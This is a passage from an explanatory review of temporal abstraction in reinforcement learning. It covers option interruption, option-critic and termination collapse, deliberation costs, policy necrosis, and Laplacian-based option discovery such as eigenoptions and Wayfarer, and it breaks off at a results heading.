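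- **−8:** The agent goes right and reaches the corner in one step. If it doesn't jump, it steps out of the corner and back in to try again, at a cost of two steps. On average it fails once before it succeeds, so it needs 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps.
- **−14:** The agent goes right, but its first subgoal is four cells above the corner. If it jumps to the top of the corridor, it has to walk four cells back down, which is as far as it would have walked up without the jump. It takes 14 steps either way.

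Training for commitment favours the left route because the large jump on the right is no use to an agent that has to go back for its subgoal. Switching to step-by-step execution without retraining saves one step, and training for it as well saves three more. As in the last case, a policy trained for step-by-step execution can do worse than the original policy when the agent has to commit.

Liu and Jing designed this gridworld to make both losses visible, so the four returns are little guide to the size of the losses in ordinary tasks. However, they prove that the cases that returned −8, −11, −12 and −14 here rank in that order, from best to worst and with ties possible, in any two-level hierarchy with fixed lower-level policies. The proof assumes that each higher-level policy is optimal for the kind of execution it was trained for.

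### Hierarchies with more levels

In a two-level hierarchy, an agent with an optimal higher-level policy loses nothing by choosing an option again at every step, because it can keep the current option if that is still the best choice. With three or more levels, the agent may be unable to choose the current option again.

Suppose a delivery robot's top level is rewarded for speed and chooses between two routes. On the first route, a middle level rewarded for saving battery chooses between a lift and a ramp, and the top level can't make that choice itself. The robot is on its way to the lift when someone clears the ramp, which uses less power. For the top-level task, continuing to the lift is worth −5, taking the ramp is worth −9, and the second route is worth −7. If the robot chooses again from the top, the middle level would now take the ramp on the first route, so the best available value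 is −7, compared with −5 if the robot commits to the lift.

Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this kind, in which no task has finished but returning control to the top leads the agent to an action worth less to the top-level task. They prove that step-by-step execution remains optimal under a compatibility condition, which requires either that the hierarchy have only two levels or that the top-level task be able to choose everything a lower-level task can. The robot would satisfy the condition if its top-level task could also choose the lift, the ramp, and any actions used to carry them out. The top-level task could then choose the lift again and keep the value of −5.

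A hierarchy that fails this condition can still benefit from interruption. Liu and Jing also prove that changing when control returns to a higher level can't lower value if the expected value is at least as high after the change as before it, wherever the change applies. The robot can therefore compare the two values first and carry on to the lift.

### Exploring with commitment

Reconsidering an option before it ends helps an agent that already knows its options' values, but may hurt one that is still exploring. In the earlier eleven-by-eleven grid, an agent that picked at random among options for walking to a wall had a good chance of reaching the far corner quickly, but only because it ran each option to the end. If it chooses a new option at random at every step, it moves exactly like a random walk and loses that advantage.

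*TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple form of commitment in which the agent picks an action and then how many times to repeat it. On a six-by-ten grid with a cliff, it learned to reach the goal with a 100% success rate about twelve times faster than ordinary Q-learning. Exploration explains only part of this speedup. The agent also learns from every shorter stretch within a run of repeated actions, so repeating an action seven times gives it 28 stretches to learn from, including the full run. Intra-option learning uses fragments of an option in a similar way.

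TempoRL's advantage over Q-learning depended on how the agents explored. Biedenkapp and colleagues scored learning speed on a scale where values closer to 1 are better. On their zigzag grid, when the share of random choices fell gradually from 100% to zero, TempoRL scored 0.92 and Q-learning 0.57. When both agents chose at random 10% of the time throughout, most of the advantage disappeared, with TempoRL scoring 0.99 and Q-learning 0.95. These grids are also deterministic, so an agent that has chosen the right number of repetitions gains nothing by stopping early.

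Liu and Jing found that agents which chose a new option at every step from the beginning of training did worse than agents that committed. Besides weakening exploration, early interruption breaks up the experience that each option needs for its own training, because another option takes over before the first has finished. (An agent that learns its own termination functions can run into a similar problem if its options come to stop after almost every step.)

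They therefore separate how the agent collects experience, what it learns to optimise, and how it acts after training. In their one-stage method, the agent commits to options while it collects experience but learns the values of step-by-step execution:

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ r + γ max over o′ of Q(s′, o′) ]

This is the intra-option update with the termination probability set to 1. The options keep their own termination functions and are trained with a separate set of values. In the two-stage method, the agent first trains everything with commitment, then freezes the options and retrains the higher-level policy step by step.

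Liu and Jing tested both methods with option-critic, an algorithm that learns options and the policy over them from the task reward. They used two versions of the four-rooms grid, one in which a move sometimes slips to a neighbouring cell and one in which the agent sometimes teleports to a random cell. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the probability of a slip or teleport was one third.

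| | Committed | Step by step, same policy | One-stage training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, 4 options | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| Slips, 8 options | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| Teleports, 4 options | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 | 104.9 |
| Teleports, 8 options | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 | 69.6 |

Across all twelve combinations of event type, probability and number of options, changing only the execution reduced the number of steps by 6% to 28%. One-stage training reduced it by a further 10% to 61%, and did better than two-stage training in ten of the twelve. Liu and Jing attribute the weaker two-stage results to freezing the options, because the retrained policy uses them in different states and at different frequencies.

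The largest reduction, with slips and four options, is imprecise because the average of 41.8 steps had a standard deviation of 35.1 across policies. The evaluation also kept a 10% chance of choosing an option at random. Under commitment, the agent may follow a randomly chosen option until it ends, rather than for only one step. Some of the gain from changing the execution may therefore come from recovering sooner from random choices.

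The results on simulated robots were more mixed. Liu and Jing took policies trained with Hierarchical Actor-Critic, in which a higher level sets subgoals for a lower one, and changed only their execution, from commitment to step-by-step. This raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1% for a four-legged robot that was sometimes moved to a random place on the map. In one run with commitment, the robot stalled for 13 steps after such a move, apparently because its old subgoal was now too far away. In three tasks without these moves, the success rate rose by only two to three percentage points. In a running task with a different algorithm, retraining with step-by-step execution raised the average return by 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, but both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

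Liu and Jing caution that other algorithms may do worse after switching to step-by-step execution, especially if the higher-level policy is still far from optimal. When subgoals run for a fixed number of steps, the higher level may have learned only the value of a complete run, so it can't compare a half-finished one with the alternatives. They suggest including the elapsed time in the subgoal so that the agent can learn the value of finishing what it has started.

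## Learning options from reward

In most of the experiments so far, a designer wrote the options. In option discovery, the agent has to construct each option's initiation set, policy and termination function from experience. Klissarov and colleagues describe the problem as combinatorial, because the agent has to specify every part of every option jointly. On a grid with 104 cells and four moves, a single option has about 10¹²⁵ possible versions, even if its policy and termination function are deterministic.

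Many methods narrow the search for options by choosing subgoals and then learning a policy to reach each one. In the worst case, learning those policies can take as much data and computation as solving the whole task, as *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) points out. The paper's option-critic algorithm adjusts the options directly to increase the task reward, without subgoals, and the designer only has to choose the number of options. It assumes that every option can start in any state, so the agent learns the policies and termination functions but not the initiation sets. Bacon and colleagues call this assumption perhaps the biggest remaining limitation of their work.

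### How option-critic works

Option-critic is a policy gradient method. Q-learning estimates values and derives a policy from them, whereas a policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the expected return. On the four-rooms grid, each option has a preference w(s, a) for every move in every cell, and its policy is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(w(s, a) / τ)

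The temperature τ determines how strongly the policy favours the preferred move. At a low temperature, even a tiny difference in preference makes the policy almost deterministic. The termination probability in each cell also depends on an adjustable number.

At each time step, the agent does the following:

1. It takes an action from the current option's policy and observes the reward and the next state s′.
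2. It updates its value estimates (the "critic") with the intra-option rule.
3. It adjusts the option's policy.
4. It adjusts the option's termination probability in s′.
5. It stops the option with probability β(s′). If the option stops, the agent picks another, usually the one with the highest value.

The policy adjustment uses the value of taking action a while option o is running:

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′, o)

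Here U(s′, o) is, as before, the value of arriving in s′ with the option still running. Bacon and colleagues prove that the gradient of the return with respect to the policy parameters θ is

Σ d(s, o) Σ over a of [ ∂π(a | s)/∂θ ] Q(s, o, a)

where d(s, o) is the discounted frequency with which the agent is in s while running o. The gradient shifts probability towards actions with higher values. If an option picks left and right equally often in some cell, and right is worth 5 and left is worth 3, the update makes right more likely. These values include the reward that the agent collects after the option ends, so the policy learns to serve the whole task. A policy trained to reach a subgoal takes into account only its own reward.

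For the termination gradient, it helps to rewrite U as

U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′) [ Q(s′, o) − V(s′) ]

The bracket is the advantage of continuing with the option over choosing again. In the earlier example of an agent heading for the east door, continuing was worth 5 and the best option was worth 6, so the advantage was −1. Raising the termination probability from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore raise U from 5.2 to 5.3. Summed over everything the agent might encounter, the gradient with respect to the termination parameters ϑ is

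− Σ d(s′, o) [ ∂β(s′)/∂ϑ ] [ Q(s′, o) − V(s′) ]

where d now weights each state by how often the agent arrives there with o running. If continuing is worse than choosing again, β rises, and if continuing is better, β falls. This is a gradual version of interrupting an option when another becomes more valuable.

Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic on the four-rooms grid. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal from the east doorway to a random cell in the lower right room. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two agents that used only primitive actions. It had also learned the first task about as fast as they did, despite having to learn its options at the same time. The options were most likely to stop near doorways, although the algorithm contained no information about doorways. On three of four Atari games, a neural network agent with eight options scored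 higher than the original deep Q-network.

### Why the options shrink

Suppose that the agent always picks the option with the highest value. Then V(s) is the maximum of the option values, and

Q(s, o) ≤ max over o′ of Q(s, o′) = V(s)

The advantage of continuing is therefore never positive, so the termination gradient can raise β but never lower it. If the current option is the best one, the update is zero. But estimates fluctuate during training, and whenever the current option falls slightly behind another, its probability of stopping rises. If each state has its own table entry, no later update reverses this increase. The options get shorter until most last a single step.

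In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) analyse the rule towards which this gradient moves. Under that rule, an option continues only if continuing is worth strictly more than choosing again. If the agent uses the same values to stop options and to select them, this condition never holds, so the option always stops. When the old option is still the best, the agent picks it again. The agent therefore behaves exactly like one whose options all last one step.

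Following the gradient of the task reward tends to shorten options. Primitive actions are enough to represent an optimal policy, so the agent gains no reward by continuing an option once a better choice is available. Bacon and colleagues observed this shortening in their Atari experiments and expected it for this reason.

The task reward also doesn't stop one option from taking over. Since every option can start anywhere, a single option with an optimal policy can solve the whole task, and the others can't improve on it. The gradient can lead to this outcome when the agent sometimes picks an inferior option, because V(s) is then an average of the options' values and the best option can have a positive advantage. For example, if two options are worth 6 and 5 and the agent picks the better one 90% of the time, V(s) is 5.9, so the gradient makes the better option last longer and the other stop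 sooner. An option that was best in every state would eventually run for the entire episode.

### A price on switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, argue that options are useful because agents have limited time to compute. Choosing an option takes deliberation, whereas following one is cheap. They therefore charge the agent a deliberation cost η each time an option ends, and maximise

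expected discounted reward − η × expected discounted number of terminations

If an option continues with the same probability κ at every step, the average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, an option that always stops after one step costs 0.02 per step. An option that lasts twenty steps on average has κ = 0.95 and costs about 0.0012 per step.

The cost also changes the termination gradient, in which the advantage of continuing becomes

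Q(s′, o) − V(s′) + η

The agent now tends to keep an option unless choosing again is better by more than η. If continuing is worth 5.99 and the best option is worth 6, setting η to 0.02 changes the advantage of continuing from −0.01 to +0.01, and the termination probability falls. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 in their Atari experiments to stop the options from shrinking. Harb and colleagues showed that such a margin follows from a switching cost if the agent counts only the immediate cost, and they also tested a version that includes the cost of future switches.

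In the Atari experiments, the termination probability quickly rose to 100% without the cost. Adding the cost made options last longer. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent followed one option along a path and usually switched at intersections. The table gives the final scores for the version that counts only the immediate cost.

| η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
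| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost improved the score on all four games, most of all on Hero. But the table has only one score per setting, and the version that includes future costs was erratic. It scored 700 on Asterix with η = 0.01 and 8,700 with η = 0.025, and it scored zero on Hero with η = 0.005. Harb and colleagues built their agent on A3C, which doesn't use options. A3C's published scores on Asterix, Breakout and Hero were higher than those of any agent in the table, though its evaluation used different starting positions. The results therefore support the claim that the cost prevents termination collapse more strongly than the claim that options improve play.

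A more basic objection is that the designer now has a large influence on how often the agent switches options, although the agent still learns where to switch. Harb and colleagues chose the range of η to suit the typical size of the values in these games, and they note that a game with many large rewards needs a larger cost for the same effect. Liu and Jing call such remedies stopgaps because they hold the termination probability down without removing the reason it rises.

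The objection is weaker when switching options uses real time or resources. Shen and Henderson (2026, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*) applied option-critic with a deliberation cost to gpt-oss-20b, a language model whose layers each contain 32 sub-networks called experts. The model uses only a few experts for each token, or piece of text, but the selection changes constantly. If the experts don't all fit in fast memory, the computer has to keep loading new ones. They treated a set of 16 permitted experts as an option and trained the model to keep each set for longer while staying close to its original predictions.

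On a set of mathematics problems, the original model scored 71.5% and would have needed a new set of experts at 58.6% of tokens. With η = 0.02, the trained model scored 64.0% and switched at 4.1% of tokens. With η = 0.04, it scored 55.0% and switched at 1.2%. Each setting had only one training run and 200 test questions, so the accuracies are uncertain by six or seven percentage points. The designer still has to choose η by deciding how much accuracy to give up for less switching.

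### More options without longer actions

If options shrink to single steps, it is unclear why option-critic reaches the goal faster on the four-rooms grid when it has more of them. To investigate this, Liu and Jing trained 350 agents with different random seeds for each of one, two, four and eight options, keeping the original learning rates and temperature. After 1,000 episodes, they froze each agent and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The frozen agents still chose options at random 10% of the time, but chose moves without additional exploration.

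In one grid experiment, every step had a reward of −1. One group of agents learned when to stop their options. A second group had to stop after every step, and a third did too but made a random move 10% of the time during training. The table gives the expected number of steps, averaged over five versions of the grid with different amounts of random slipping or teleporting.

| Options | Learned termination | Forced to stop every step | Forced to stop, with random moves in training |
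|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Forcing the options to stop removed all temporal extension but did not reduce the benefit of having more options. The differences between the first two groups are within statistical uncertainty.

When the agent received a reward only at the goal, the effect of learned termination depended on the number of options. Liu and Jing measured the average number of steps over the last 100 training episodes. With two options, agents that learned when to stop an option took 12% to 24% fewer steps than agents that were forced to stop. With four options, the two groups were within 5% of each other, and with eight, the agents that learned when to stop took 11% to 37% more steps.

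Liu and Jing argue that a learned termination rule can block exploration. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and another always gives 1/2. With probability 1/16, the first two attempts at the better option both give nothing, which leaves its estimate at 0. An exploring agent would normally try it again, but not if it is running the other option and its termination rule compares only the current estimates. Continuing then looks better (0.5 against 0), so the agent never returns to the better option and loses 0.25 per step on average. An agent that chooses again at every step eventually corrects the mistake. The rule can also help, by preventing pointless exploration when the agent is already running the best option.

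This argument fits the pattern in the results but doesn't fully explain it, because the proof applies to an agent that adds a bonus to the value of options it has rarely tried. The agents on the four-rooms grid had no such bonus and explored by occasionally picking an option at random.

### Options that lock onto the wrong move

The last column of the table suggests another reason why extra options help. A single option that is available everywhere is just an ordinary policy. When trained with random moves, this policy needed 36.5 steps, far fewer than eight options trained without random moves.

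Liu and Jing trace the problem to the original settings, a learning rate of 0.25 and a temperature of 0.001. With these settings, the algorithm multiplies a move's estimated advantage by 250 before converting it into a probability. If all four moves start equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises a move's probability from 25% to 71%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. Early in training the estimates are almost meaningless, so the option commits to a nearly arbitrary move. It then hardly ever tries the others, and the update for the move it takes shrinks to almost nothing.

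They call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a state if it has committed to an action that no optimal policy would take there. With a reward of −1 per step, this means a move that doesn't shorten the route to the goal. The table shows results for the version of the grid with the most teleporting. Its third column gives a separate calculation of what would happen if every option committed to a random move in each cell, independently of the others.

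| Options | Cells where all options are necrotic | Expected if moves were random | Steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.2% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 220.5 |

In 65 of the grid's 103 cells, two of the four moves shorten the route, so a random move is wrong half the time. In the other 38, only one move shortens it, so a random move is wrong three quarters of the time. With eight options, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 0.4% in the first kind of cell and 10% in the second, or 3.9% averaged over all the cells.

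The individual options did not improve as their number grew: the average option was necrotic in about 59% of cells whether the agent had one option or eight. Liu and Jing conclude that extra options provide redundancy, since they are less likely to all fail in the same place. Eight independent options with a failure rate of 59.4% would all fail together only 1.5% of the time. The observed rate was higher, so Liu and Jing also infer that the options' failures overlap somewhat more than chance would predict. But the 1.5% figure assumes that every cell is equally difficult, and allowing for the number of good moves in each cell accounts for the whole difference.

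The close match suggests that the options in this experiment learned almost nothing about which way to go. Eight options with arbitrary moves will usually include a good one, and the policy over options can learn which to pick in each cell, which is in effect ordinary Q-learning over primitive actions. It learns this imperfectly. In 42.7% of cases the agent with eight options preferred a necrotic option when a usable one was available.

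To test whether exploration could repair the damage, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes with a reward only at the goal. They then copied each agent and continued training both copies, one as before and the other with 10% random moves. Neither copy made these random moves in the final evaluation. With a single option, exploration reduced the expected number of steps from 306.7 to 55.4, and all 350 agents improved. The number fell from 152.9 to 67.2 with two options and from 79.1 to 69.3 with four. With eight, it rose slightly, from 56.4 to 60.4, so one option with exploration did about as well as eight without it.

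These results also cast some doubt on the original comparison. Bacon and colleagues used the same low temperature for the agents without options, so those agents may have recovered slowly after the goal changed because they had stopped exploring. But Liu and Jing kept the goal in one place, so they did not test this directly.

### How far the result extends

The most precise findings come from one small grid, with settings that make premature commitment especially likely. Detecting necrosis also requires knowing the optimal actions, which is rarely possible in a large environment.

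Liu and Jing also ran experiments with neural networks in two continuous versions of the four rooms. In one, each action moved the agent directly, and in the other it changed the agent's velocity. Exploration again helped in both. With one option, the agents took 977 and 970 steps on average. Making random moves, 10% of the time in the first version and 50% in the second, reduced this to 299 and 250. A reward for keeping the policy varied reduced it to 207 and 156.

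With eight options, learning when to terminate an option reduced the number of steps by 29.0% in the first version and increased it by 16.4% in the second, but both estimates were too imprecise to establish the direction of the effect. The Atari agents described earlier also received a bonus for varied option policies, so they may not have had necrosis to the same degree.

The study gives good reason to doubt that more options improve option-critic's performance on this grid by lasting longer. It provides much less evidence about options learned by other means, since its argument about termination applies only when an agent learns its termination rule by maximising the task reward, not when options stop at a subgoal or after a fixed number of steps. Liu and Jing leave open whether a deliberation cost, or a rule that rewards predictable endings, could be proved to help. Their experiments cover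 only one task at a time, so they don't measure what an agent might gain by reusing its options on another.

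## Deriving options from the structure of the environment

Option-critic can learn little about its options until the agent finds a reward, so it is least useful where rewards are rare. But from its first step, an agent can learn how states connect, whatever its task. In an office building, for example, most journeys pass through a few doorways, and an agent that has explored for a while can identify them without knowing where it will have to go.

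### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the environment. Doorways are the standard example. Klissarov and colleagues also count picking up a key in a video game, since the key gives access to new levels. A bottleneck is easy to turn into an option. The agent receives an intrinsic reward for reaching the bottleneck and learns a policy that collects this reward, and the option ends on arrival.

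Finding the bottlenecks is the hard part. The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* credit Digney (1998) with using frequently visited states as subgoals. But visit counts can miss a doorway, because on a grid where a blocked move leaves the agent in place, a random walk spends no more time in a doorway than in any other cell in the long run.

In 2001, McGovern and Barto compared visits on successful and unsuccessful trajectories. Their score for a state s, called its diverse density, is

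DD(s) = Π over successes of P(s) × Π over failures of [1 − P(s)]

where P(s) is the share of a trajectory's steps that the agent spends in s. Suppose an agent reaches a goal in the next room twice and fails once, taking ten steps each time. The doorway appears once in each success and never in the failure, so it scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01. A cell in the first room that appears once in each success and five times in the failure scores 0.005. The method only works once the agent has reached the goal a few times, so it can't help with finding the goal in the first place.

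Other methods treat the environment as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge between any two states that are one step apart. For example, six states might form two clusters. A, B and C are all neighbours of one another, as are D, E and F, and a single edge between C and D links the clusters.

Q-Cut (Menache et al., 2002) finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal would separate a start state from a goal. In the example, removing the edge between C and D separates A from F, whereas isolating A would require removing two edges. Q-Cut needs a graph of the whole environment, so Şimşek and colleagues later applied cuts to smaller graphs, each containing only the states from one episode. Şimşek and Barto (2008) instead used betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states. C and D each lie on the shortest path between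 six pairs of states, and the other four states lie on none.

Bottlenecks such as doorways depend on the transition rule and not on the reward, so the same bottleneck is useful for many goals. However, most methods for finding bottlenecks need an explicit list of states and edges, which makes them hard to apply to large or continuous environments. Klissarov and colleagues write that, with a few exceptions, researchers do not understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

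### The graph Laplacian

The graph Laplacian, L, is a matrix that describes the same connections. Each diagonal entry is a state's number of neighbours, and the entry for two neighbouring states is −1. All other entries are 0. For the six states above, it is

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
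| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

An eigenvector e assigns a number to each state so that multiplying by L only rescales the numbers: Le = λe. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. It measures how sharply the numbers change between neighbours, because for any assignment

eᵀLe = Σ over edges of [ e(i) − e(j) ]²

and for an eigenvector this sum equals λ times the sum of its squared entries.

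The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number. The second eigenvector is the smoothest assignment whose numbers add up to zero. In the example, its eigenvalue is about 0.44 and its values are

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

For state A, the first row of the matrix gives 2 × 1 − 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, which is λ times A's value. The signs separate the two clusters because the numbers must include both positive and negative values, and the assignment is smoothest if most of the change happens on the one edge between the clusters.

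The next eigenvalue is 3. One of its eigenvectors gives A the value 1, B the value −1 and every other state 0, so it distinguishes two states within a cluster. In general, the first few eigenvectors describe the large-scale layout of an environment and later ones describe finer detail. (Many methods use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for states having different numbers of neighbours.)

### Eigenoptions

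Researchers first used these eigenvectors as features for approximating value functions. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, used them to define options. They give the agent an intrinsic reward equal to the change in an eigenvector's value:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each one defines two rewards, one for increasing the value and one for decreasing it. In the example, an agent with the second reward collects 0.44 + 1.12 + 0.44 = 2 by going from A through C and D to F. If it goes back, it loses the same amount. The agent receives some reward at almost every step, so this reward is easier to learn from than one it receives only on arrival.

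The resulting option is called an eigenoption. It stops wherever no available move has a positive value, and it can start in any other state. In the example, one eigenoption takes the agent to E or F and the other takes it to A or B. In the four-rooms grid, the first two eigenoptions lead to opposite corners, so they pass through the doorways but do not stop there.

Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) prove in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* that every eigenoption has at least one stopping state if the environment is finite, the agent can get from any state to any other, and γ is below 1. The discounted sum of an eigenoption's rewards equals a weighted average of the values of the states the agent visits later, minus the value of the state where it started. If the agent starts at the state with the highest value, that average can't exceed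 the starting value, so no policy can earn a positive return and the option stops there. With a low γ, the average depends mostly on nearby states, so the option may stop at a local peak.

Eigenoptions from smoother eigenvectors tend to last longer, so the full set gives the agent behaviours at several time scales. But there can be up to twice as many eigenoptions as states, and the theory does not determine how many to keep.

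Adding too few eigenoptions can make exploration slower than adding none. Machado and colleagues measured diffusion time, the expected number of decisions an agent needs to get from one state to another when it chooses randomly among primitive actions and options. In the four-rooms grid, the first few eigenoptions greatly increased the average diffusion time because they kept returning the agent to the same few places, like the option in the earlier corridor example that returned it to the start. The agent needed 12 eigenoptions to beat a random walk in this grid, and 10 in an empty ten-by-ten room. Diffusion time counts an option as one decision however long it lasts, which favours long options.

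An agent that uses options only occasionally is less likely to get stuck. Machado and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent that explored 5% of the time by choosing at random among primitive actions and options. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning, and they did no harm in any of ten randomly chosen tasks. But the researchers computed the options from a complete map of the grid, so the comparison leaves out the work needed to discover them.

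### Covering options

Jinnai and colleagues introduced covering options in 2019 to reduce the cover time, the expected number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. The method uses only the second eigenvector. One option goes from the state with the lowest value in that eigenvector to the state with the highest, and a second option goes the other way. The method then adds an edge between the two states to the graph, recomputes the eigenvector and repeats.

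In the six-state example, A and B tie for the highest value and E and F for the lowest, so the first pair of options might connect A and F. Adding this edge raises the second eigenvalue from 0.44 to 1, because there are now two links between the clusters. B and E have the extreme values in the new eigenvector, so the next pair connects them. Each round is guaranteed to lower an upper bound on the cover time.

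Each covering option is available in only one state, so covering options avoid the trap that eigenoptions can create, but an agent rarely gets to use them. They did not improve the Q-learning agent's performance in any of the ten tasks. When Machado and colleagues estimated the eigenvectors from the agent's own experience, covering options substantially increased the average diffusion time, while eigenoptions still reduced it once there were enough of them. The agent seldom used a new covering option, so the next round often produced a similar one. Later versions let covering options start and stop in whole regions.

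### The successor representation

An agent does not have to build a graph to find these eigenvectors. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state:

Ψ(s, j) = expected discounted number of visits to j, starting from s

For example, suppose an agent in the six-state environment picks one of three moves at random, and in A, B, E and F one of the moves leaves it in place. With γ = 0.9, an agent starting in A makes an expected 2.21 discounted visits to B but only 0.79 to F.

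The agent can learn the table from individual steps, much as it learns values in Q-learning. After moving from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j:

Ψ(s, j) ← (1 − α) Ψ(s, j) + α [ 1(s = j) + γ Ψ(s′, j) ]

Here 1(s = j) equals 1 if s is j and 0 otherwise.

The eigenvectors of this table are closely related to those of the Laplacian. In the example, a random move changes the expected value of an eigenvector by a factor of 1 − λ/3. Adding up all future steps, with discounting, gives the corresponding eigenvalue of Ψ:

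1 / [ 1 − γ (1 − λ/3) ]

This is 10 for the constant eigenvector, 4.3 for the one that separates the clusters, and 1 for those with λ = 3. The eigenvectors are therefore the same but in the opposite order, so the smoothest have the largest eigenvalues. Machado and colleagues state the general result for a uniformly random policy in an environment where moves are deterministic and reversible. The successor representation is also defined for other environments, such as those with one-way doors, but the equivalence may not hold there.

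The successor representation also lets an agent combine options without further learning. A policy's value is the sum over states of its expected visits times the reward, so its value under a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of its values under each reward. An agent that knows the value of each option under each intrinsic reward can therefore evaluate all its options under a new mixture of those rewards. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of the options, and the resulting option does at least as well on the mixture as the best original option. In the empty ten-by-ten room, ten eigenoptions stopped in 16 different cells, while combinations of them stopped in 96. When the agent could also use combinations, four learned eigenoptions were enough to beat a random walk in both the empty room and the four-rooms grid.

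### Learning a representation and options in turn

The eigenvectors describe only the states that the agent has visited. If it has never left the first room, its options can't lead to the others. Machado and colleagues propose a cycle in which the agent repeats five steps:

1. It collects experience.
2. It updates its representation of how states connect.
3. It derives an intrinsic reward from the representation.
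4. It learns a policy that maximises this reward.
5. It decides where the new option can start and stop, and adds it to its set.

The new option helps the agent reach places that it previously visited rarely or never, which improves the representation in the next round.

They tested the cycle with an algorithm called covering eigenoptions, in which the agent learns one eigenoption per round. The agent started each episode in the top right corner of the four-rooms grid and had 100 steps, too few to visit every cell. After each episode, it updated its successor representation and used the top eigenvector to learn an option that led away from the states it had visited most. At each decision, it had a 5% chance of picking an option instead of a primitive action.

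Over 100 runs, the agent took an average of 2,301 steps to visit every cell, compared with 27,032 for a random walk. Its slowest run took 5,793 steps, while the slowest random walk took 95,118. This is good evidence that incomplete experience can still produce useful options, although a random walk is a weak baseline. The agent saved steps in the environment but not computation, since it replayed its stored experience 100 times to update the representation and 1,000 times to learn each option.

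### Wayfarer

A video game can have millions of possible screens, too many for a table with an entry for every pair of states. A neural network can instead learn eigenfunctions, which give a value to any observation, including ones the agent has never seen. Training pushes the network to give similar values to observations close together in time, while keeping the eigenfunctions distinct. Skill-learning methods based on distances between states use a related idea.

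Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, use this approach in an agent called Wayfarer, which discovers options while it learns a game from the screen. It has three neural networks:

- The representation network estimates six eigenfunctions.
- The skill network learns ten options. The first eigenfunction is constant and so gives no reward, but each of the other five produces one option that increases its value and one that decreases it.
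- The main network estimates how much task reward will follow from each of the 18 primitive actions and ten options. The agent picks the highest estimate, with some random noise to encourage exploration.

The networks learn simultaneously from a shared store of experience. Task reward is not part of the options' own rewards, but it affects which options the agent chooses, and so what experience the other two networks learn from.

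The original eigenoptions stop at a peak of their eigenvector. Wayfarer's options stop with probability 0.2 at every step, so they last five steps on average, or about a third of a second of play. This rule doesn't need accurate values, and it can't collapse to single steps as option-critic's learned termination can. However, the agent has to keep choosing the same option to travel far with it.

When the agent starts an option, it stores that choice in its experience, but for each later step of the option it stores only the primitive action it took. This lets the main network learn to reproduce the option's behaviour with primitive actions. The network's updates combine three steps of reward with the best value available afterwards, even if the option is still running. The agent therefore commits to an option while collecting experience but learns values as if it could choose again after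 three steps. This resembles the one-stage training that Liu and Jing proposed.

#### Filtering out what the agent does not control

A smooth eigenfunction can track something the agent can't influence, such as a countdown timer. An option based on it would then be rewarded for the passing of time. In the game Freeway, where the agent moves up and down to cross a road, the smoothest non-constant eigenfunction learned directly from the screen followed the two slowest cars.

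To prevent this, Wayfarer also trains the representation network on a second task, inverse dynamics. The network receives two observations from a few steps apart and predicts the action the agent took after the first one. The agent's position helps with this prediction, but the movement of the traffic does not. With this extra task, the smoothest eigenfunction in Freeway followed the agent's vertical position. The main network processes the screen separately, so the agent can still consider the cars when deciding whether to cross.

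#### Results on ten hard Atari games

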